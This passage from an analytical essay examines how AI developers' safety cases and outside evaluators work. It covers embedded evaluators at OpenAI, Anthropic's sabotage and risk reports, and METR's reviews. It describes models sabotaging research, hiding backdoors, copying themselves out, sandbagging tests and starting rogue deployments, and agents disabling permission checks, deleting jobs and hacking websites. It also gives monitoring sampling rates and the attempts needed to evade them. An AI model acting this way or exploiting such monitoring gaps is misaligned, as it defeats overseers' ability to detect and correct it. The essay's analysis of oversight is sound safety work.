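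| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own analysis tools |

The evaluators' financial terms differ. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI and other developers have given it access and free use of their models. Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi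 compares this role to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose any refusal to confirm. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain these limits as an essential part of the deal.

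Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a reassuring public report would not cover them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

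Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Another critic, thezvi, objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

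The limits matter most for Apollo because three of the four claims it will assess are negative: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, and models have not attempted it in internal use. As with any empty log, finding no attempts would support the last claim only if Apollo had nearly all the records of internal use, or a random sample of them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions that it agrees with OpenAI. A clean result would therefore not show what happened in other periods. Nightingale's researchers warn in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

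Transluce and METR would probably get a principal grade of 2 under the protocol. Neither takes payment, but no third party appointed them and they have no enforceable right of access. If they rely on ordinary company records, the evidence grade is 1, which caps the overall grade at 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest at least 2 for high-risk systems. OpenAI could improve the grade without giving anyone more access, by regularly depositing signed fingerprints of its logs with an outside party.

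### Does dependence on developers spoil the evidence?

Developers can refuse access to an evaluator whose last report embarrassed them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products encourage a cordial relationship with developers. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of the developers' staff.

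Conflicts like these are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, co-author of *Assurance 2.0*, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. Other conflicts are easier to avoid, such as that of the consultancy Accenture, which has employee-like access at Anthropic as an embedded evaluator while another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's products to businesses.

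The main argument for accepting these compromises is that evaluators inside a company can find problems that outsiders would miss. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood examined internal code and documents and found several weaknesses in how the company monitored its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator who could only use the public product would have had little chance of finding these weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards.

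The terms of that pilot also show that evaluators may have to accept restrictions in exchange for access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, and they had not verified the fixes. The November agreements are better on disclosure, since Apollo and Transluce can say when restrictions affected their conclusions.

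Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what it covers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) This is a strong objection to treating a clean report as proof of safety, but a weaker one to believing the faults that evaluators report, because a developer's influence would normally push them towards saying less. A safety case can therefore largely accept the faults an embedded evaluator reports, but should credit favourable findings only for the models, periods and records that the evaluator could examine freely.

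The coding-agent company's contract could require the evaluator to draw a random sample of sessions itself, use models from a different vendor than the agent's, and list every request that the company refused, with the same fee whatever it found. To measure the evaluator's sensitivity, someone outside both organisations could mix records of staged violations into the sample. Neither an accreditation certificate nor an independence grade would provide that measurement.

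## What do AI developers' own safety arguments rely on?

AI developers' published safety arguments depend heavily on nobody having found a serious problem. Anthropic, which has explained its reasoning at length since 2025, combines tests of a model's behaviour, evidence that the model can't do great harm in secret, and monitoring that should catch it if it tries. In principle, each could make up for a failure of the others. But the tests and monitoring also provide much of the evidence about what the model can do in secret, so one blind spot can weaken the whole argument.

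### Anthropic's pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for a document that the company's safety policy would require once its models became more capable. That document would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Bowman and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had written such a document.

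The pilot covers sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues put this risk at "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4, which was Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being noticed.

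These claims partly back each other up, because a model with dangerous goals might still be too clumsy to act on them. But Bowman and colleagues did not consider the two claims sufficient, and also examined the main routes to sabotage one by one, taking into account the company's formal and informal safeguards.

The claim about ability goes out of date fastest. Anthropic published the full pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) on 28 October 2025, but its evidence mostly stops at 20 August and it includes only a limited discussion of newer models. A weakness in Opus 4 is poor evidence that a stronger successor has the same weakness, so Anthropic has to make this part of the argument again for each new model.

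METR, the outside evaluator, and an internal team whose job is to challenge Anthropic's safety work both reviewed the pilot. They saw evidence that the public did not, including the redacted passages. They accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence for it.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026 Anthropic had a more developed argument for a more capable model. According to METR (2026), the argument covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing safety research badly, hiding backdoors in code to help a future model, or copying itself to outside computers. For each route, Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates how strong each one is. It also makes four general claims that apply to every route.

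Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* presents the first three as a chain. Anthropic had reason to expect a model trained this way to be safe, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because its researchers had struggled to produce a subtly misaligned one deliberately. It then tested the new model and found no dangerous coherent goals. Finally, it argued that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because of its unreliability at complex tasks.

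The right-hand column below is an estimate of what would happen to the argument if each item were worthless. The last item comes from METR's review, not from Anthropic's argument.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models and training incentives | Dangerous goals were unlikely from the start | The tests would have to support the claim alone |
| Alignment tests before release | This model has no dangerous coherent goals | Only the prior expectation would remain |
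| Poor reliability on complex tasks | The model could not have undermined the tests | A clean test result would mean much less |
| Weeks of public use without a major incident | The tests did not miss something obvious | METR would have been less confident |

This argument therefore relies on the model's limited ability both to make sabotage harder and to make the alignment tests believable. A more capable model would weaken both parts of the argument, even if it scored just as well on the tests.

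### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It thought the evidence was presented clearly in general, but that several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which could be reduced by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that there might be more of the same kind.

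A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model could recognise the tests and behave well. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a measure of evidence from Good and Turing that can quantify the difference. Suppose a safe model always passes the tests, and a dangerous one would recognise them and behave well half the time. A clean result is then only twice as likely from the safe model, which gives it a weight of 0.3. If the dangerous model could pass only one time in a hundred, the weight would be 2. More tests of the same kind would not help much if the model recognises all of them.

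METR's confidence also depended on the fact that, by the time of its review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This is reasonable evidence for some safety claims and almost none for others. Somebody might well have noticed if the model had copied itself to outside computers and caused trouble there, but public use would not have revealed whether it had quietly done safety research badly inside Anthropic.

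Evidence of this kind also arrives too late to justify the release itself. A developer could work around this by releasing a model to a few users first and using their experience as evidence for a wider release, but it would have to decide in advance which problems those users could detect.

METR worked from an unredacted copy and other material Anthropic had shared. It wrote one review of the February version and another of a revised version it received on 3 March, and recommended that people read the first. Keeping both lets readers see what the company argued before an outsider pointed out the weaknesses, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted passages.

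### A conclusion that survived without its evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, which is broader than the one on Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument less favorably, finding that the evidence in the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. If 20 employees all said that the model could not replace a researcher, up to about 14% of their colleagues could still disagree (at 95% confidence), even if the 20 were a random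 sample. The staff could also all agree and be wrong.

Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as a "no", which is the same mistake as treating an empty log as evidence that nothing went wrong. This error matters more in a small survey than in a large one.

METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had concentrated on full automation when AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it replaced every researcher. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have addressed this objection.

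Even so, METR agreed with the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, but by then it had other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also lists non-public material, such as an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was accelerating.

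A safety case can therefore be bad even if its conclusion is true. A manager at the coding-agent company who read only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would miss the more useful finding that the developer's survey should not be used again in the same way.

### How the August 2026 argument fits together

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 is an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic offers to outside users.

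The argument is more formal than its predecessors. As thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides misalignment into forms it has reason to think exist and forms it does not know about. It divides the unknown forms into pervasive ones, which would show up across many inputs, and context-dependent ones, which occur under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each is the product of three factors:

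risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nothing prevents.

| Form of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about occurrence and harm | Anthropic's claim about mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

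Anthropic does not quantify these factors. The formula is true by definition, so its use is to show which factors need evidence.

Almost all of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to reason, plan and act against Anthropic's wishes without leaving evidence that its oversight would detect. If models lack this ability, a history without serious incidents is good evidence that they have no serious hidden misalignment, but models with the ability could have the same history and a great deal of hidden misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

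The evidence for the claim is that models perform poorly on tests of skills such as reasoning without writing it down or disguising their actions. thezvi objects that these tests are also evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise them and do badly on purpose, so they are least informative about the models that matter most.

The formula relies on monitoring twice. Hidden misalignment seems unlikely because the monitors have found none, and any harm seems preventable because the monitors would catch it. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic judged that a form of misalignment had a 1% chance of existing and that 10% of the resulting harm would go unprevented, which multiply to 0.1%. If the monitors couldn't detect this behaviour, both figures could be too low. The true ones might be 10% and 90%, which multiply to 9%, or 90 times the estimate.

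The nuclear rules on combined claims address this difficulty, but here the two claims look like different kinds of evidence. A reviewer could easily accept both without noticing that they come from the same monitors.

### How much of the traffic the monitors read

Anthropic's case for mitigation has four steps. A model trying to cause serious harm would probably need more than one attempt. Many of those attempts would happen under monitoring, the monitors would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then act in time. Readers can check the second step against Anthropic's figures for how much of its internal traffic the monitors cover.

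A post on a cybersecurity blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reproduces those figures. The monitors are language models that read stored traffic after the event. The last column of the table below gives the number of separate harmful outputs or tool calls needed for a 95% chance that a monitor reads at least one, assuming random and independent sampling.

| Internal traffic | Share read | Harmful items needed |
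|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and output from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent software | 25% | 11 |
| Reasoning and output that includes signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic that includes signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 15,000 |

The rows overlap, so monitors read some traffic more than once. The argument about repeated attempts works well for common agent software, but at 0.2% coverage a model could make hundreds of attempts without a monitor reading any of them. Monitors can also miss harmful items they read. If a monitor catches 60% of the harmful items it reads, the figure in the fourth row rises to about 2,500. A second stage then filters out false alarms, and may discard some real cases too, before passing about 50 sequences of actions a week to human researchers.

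According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. thezvi describes an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its past records. If each of the three incidents had involved 100 incriminating tool calls, a 0.2% sample would have had about a 45% chance of including at least one of those 300 calls.

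The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The conditions were deliberately permissive, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. But Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report, so it could neither confirm nor dismiss the concern these runs raised.

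It raised the rating to "low" because of increased uncertainty, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic later gave the same reason when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Raising the rating was a sensible way to treat an unresolved defeater, but the rating no longer follows from the argument, so a reader can't work out which new evidence would lower it again.

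### An incident with no monitoring record

In one incident described in the report, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and these were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of running jobs.

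Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The explanation matters more to the safety case than the damage does, because most of the argument is about the agent's goals. A deliberate deletion would be evidence about those goals, while a mistake would be evidence about the agent's competence.

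The sampling rates do not apply to this incident because they describe only the traffic that reaches the monitors. Anthropic says new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. At the time of the report, monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents and is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

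A second, much longer gap ran from May 2025 to April 2026, when the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests did not run on traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the report. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

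Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept, using a language model as a classifier. Excluding authorised safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. The company also argued that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

The second point makes the first much stronger. If its misses were independent, even a classifier that caught only one dangerous exchange in ten would have about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of the 50 exchanges in a sustained attempt. But a contractor who had learned to make every question look innocent could evade it all 50 times, and the search could not cover any transcripts that Anthropic had not kept.

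### Who checked the August report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how to choose outside reviewers for the company's risk reports and what access they get. But according to thezvi, the trust that can request an outside review had not done so for the August report. The published report does include a review by Claude, in which Claude raised a concern thezvi also raised, that the alignment tests may have become too easy to satisfy. A review by the developer's own model would score 0 under the protocol for grading auditors' independence, and it is no substitute for METR's.

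Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps and weaknesses, but describes the specific ones only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a good reason for secrecy, but readers of the public version can't tell whether the weaknesses are large enough to change the conclusion.

A METR staff member from outside Anthropic spent three weeks in February and March attacking part of the company's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In a correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on an earlier model, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. This matters because even a strong component cannot help with traffic that never reaches it.

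### METR's study of four companies

METR has also studied monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that the four companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. This is compatible with METR's agreement that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, because starting a small unauthorised operation is much easier than keeping it going until it causes a catastrophe.

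If agents can plausibly start such an operation, though, a safety case can no longer rely on their inability to do so. It has to show that somebody would discover the operation and shut it down, so much of the evidence must come from monitors instead of capability tests. The same agents probably could not have attempted this two years earlier, so monitoring may now be necessary for a safety argument that previously worked without it.

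METR states in its report that, except where noted, no confidential material removed at the companies' request was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on the public version without seeing the removed material. Anthropic's August report includes no comparable assurance from an outsider.

### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's public documents focus more on procedures than on safety arguments for particular models. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions about the most serious risks.

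OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The framework can show that OpenAI has a process for assessing risk, but a safety case would also have to show that the process worked for a specific model. Similarly, the coding-agent company's written scope is useful but doesn't show that its agent stayed within it.

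In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI came closer to asking for evidence before training. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's conditions for going ahead, which were to study models' behaviour in smaller training runs and evaluations, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence that the models were aligned.

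Doing this work before training matters because a model can do harm during training as well as after release. But results from small runs support claims about a large one only if the behaviour of interest doesn't first appear at the larger scale. A safety case for training would have to defend that assumption, which the small runs can't establish by themselves.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring. Before the attack, it had concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on its largest training runs, because it considered these the most dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were instead taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's incidents also turned up in traffic that it hardly sampled. Both companies had focused their monitoring where they expected problems, which left them less able to catch problems elsewhere.

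The companies would do better to reserve part of their monitoring for a random sample of all activity, including the activity that seems safest, and check their expectations against the results. OpenAI has at least tested a new monitor by replaying past incidents, which measures how well it catches kinds of misbehaviour the company already knows about.

### Safety case or risk report?

To argue that a system is "acceptably safe", a developer needs to state its standard before looking at the results. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, argue that safety cases for advanced AI have departed from established practice. They criticize missing arguments and reliance on not having found a problem, and both criticisms fit Anthropic's August report well.

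For example, thezvi thinks the claim about context-dependent misalignment is probably true, but finds little support for it beyond Anthropic's experience so far. An assurance engineer would want to know why that experience should reveal a fault that, by definition, appears only in unusual conditions.

Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that they had reduced it to a level fixed in advance. Anthropic does not claim that the report is a safety case. There are good reasons for this lighter approach while the methods are immature. Nobody can yet give a defensible failure rate for a language-model monitor, so a formal safety case might only make guesses look more official.

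Developers can also publish a lighter document sooner and be more candid in it. Anthropic released its pilot before settling every disagreement with the reviewers, and the exercise led it to change how it trains models, partly to make their written reasoning reflect more faithfully what they do. thezvi criticized many of the arguments but came to view the reports favorably because they contain alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. A company that had to prove its model was acceptably safe would have more reason to leave such facts out.

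The drawback is that no finding in a risk report counts as failure. If the risk turns out to be higher than before, the developer changes the rating and carries on, as Anthropic did in August. thezvi, who no longer takes such documents literally, notes that the company has also reworded some of its risk thresholds. For now, a risk report is better evidence about a company's problems than about its safety. Developers could fix much of this without adopting a full safety case by stating beforehand which findings would raise the rating and what they would then stop doing.

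### Do developers classify their monitors?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have assigned a safety class or an integrity level to any of its monitors. Both companies use levels for other things. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against theft of its models are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but the company says they would not stop the most capable states. OpenAI grades how dangerous a model's abilities are, and requires its strictest security for work with Astra, which may have reached the highest grade for cyber capability.

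Grading the danger resembles the first step in the nuclear method, but the next step, using that grade to decide what the monitor's makers must prove, is missing. OpenAI's framework refers to ISO 42001, but that standard covers management, not the reliability of monitors.

Anthropic's February report lists several layers of monitoring, including staff who notice odd behaviour while working, automatic review of its coding tool's sessions, checks on proposed code changes and ordinary security monitoring. If rules like the nuclear ones applied, Anthropic would have to name one of these layers as the main means of detecting sabotage and hold it to the highest standard. It would also have to assess everything that layer depends on, including the arrangements that decide whose agents get logged. Those arrangements were the weak point in the case of the deleted jobs, so even a flawless monitor would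 have missed the deletion.
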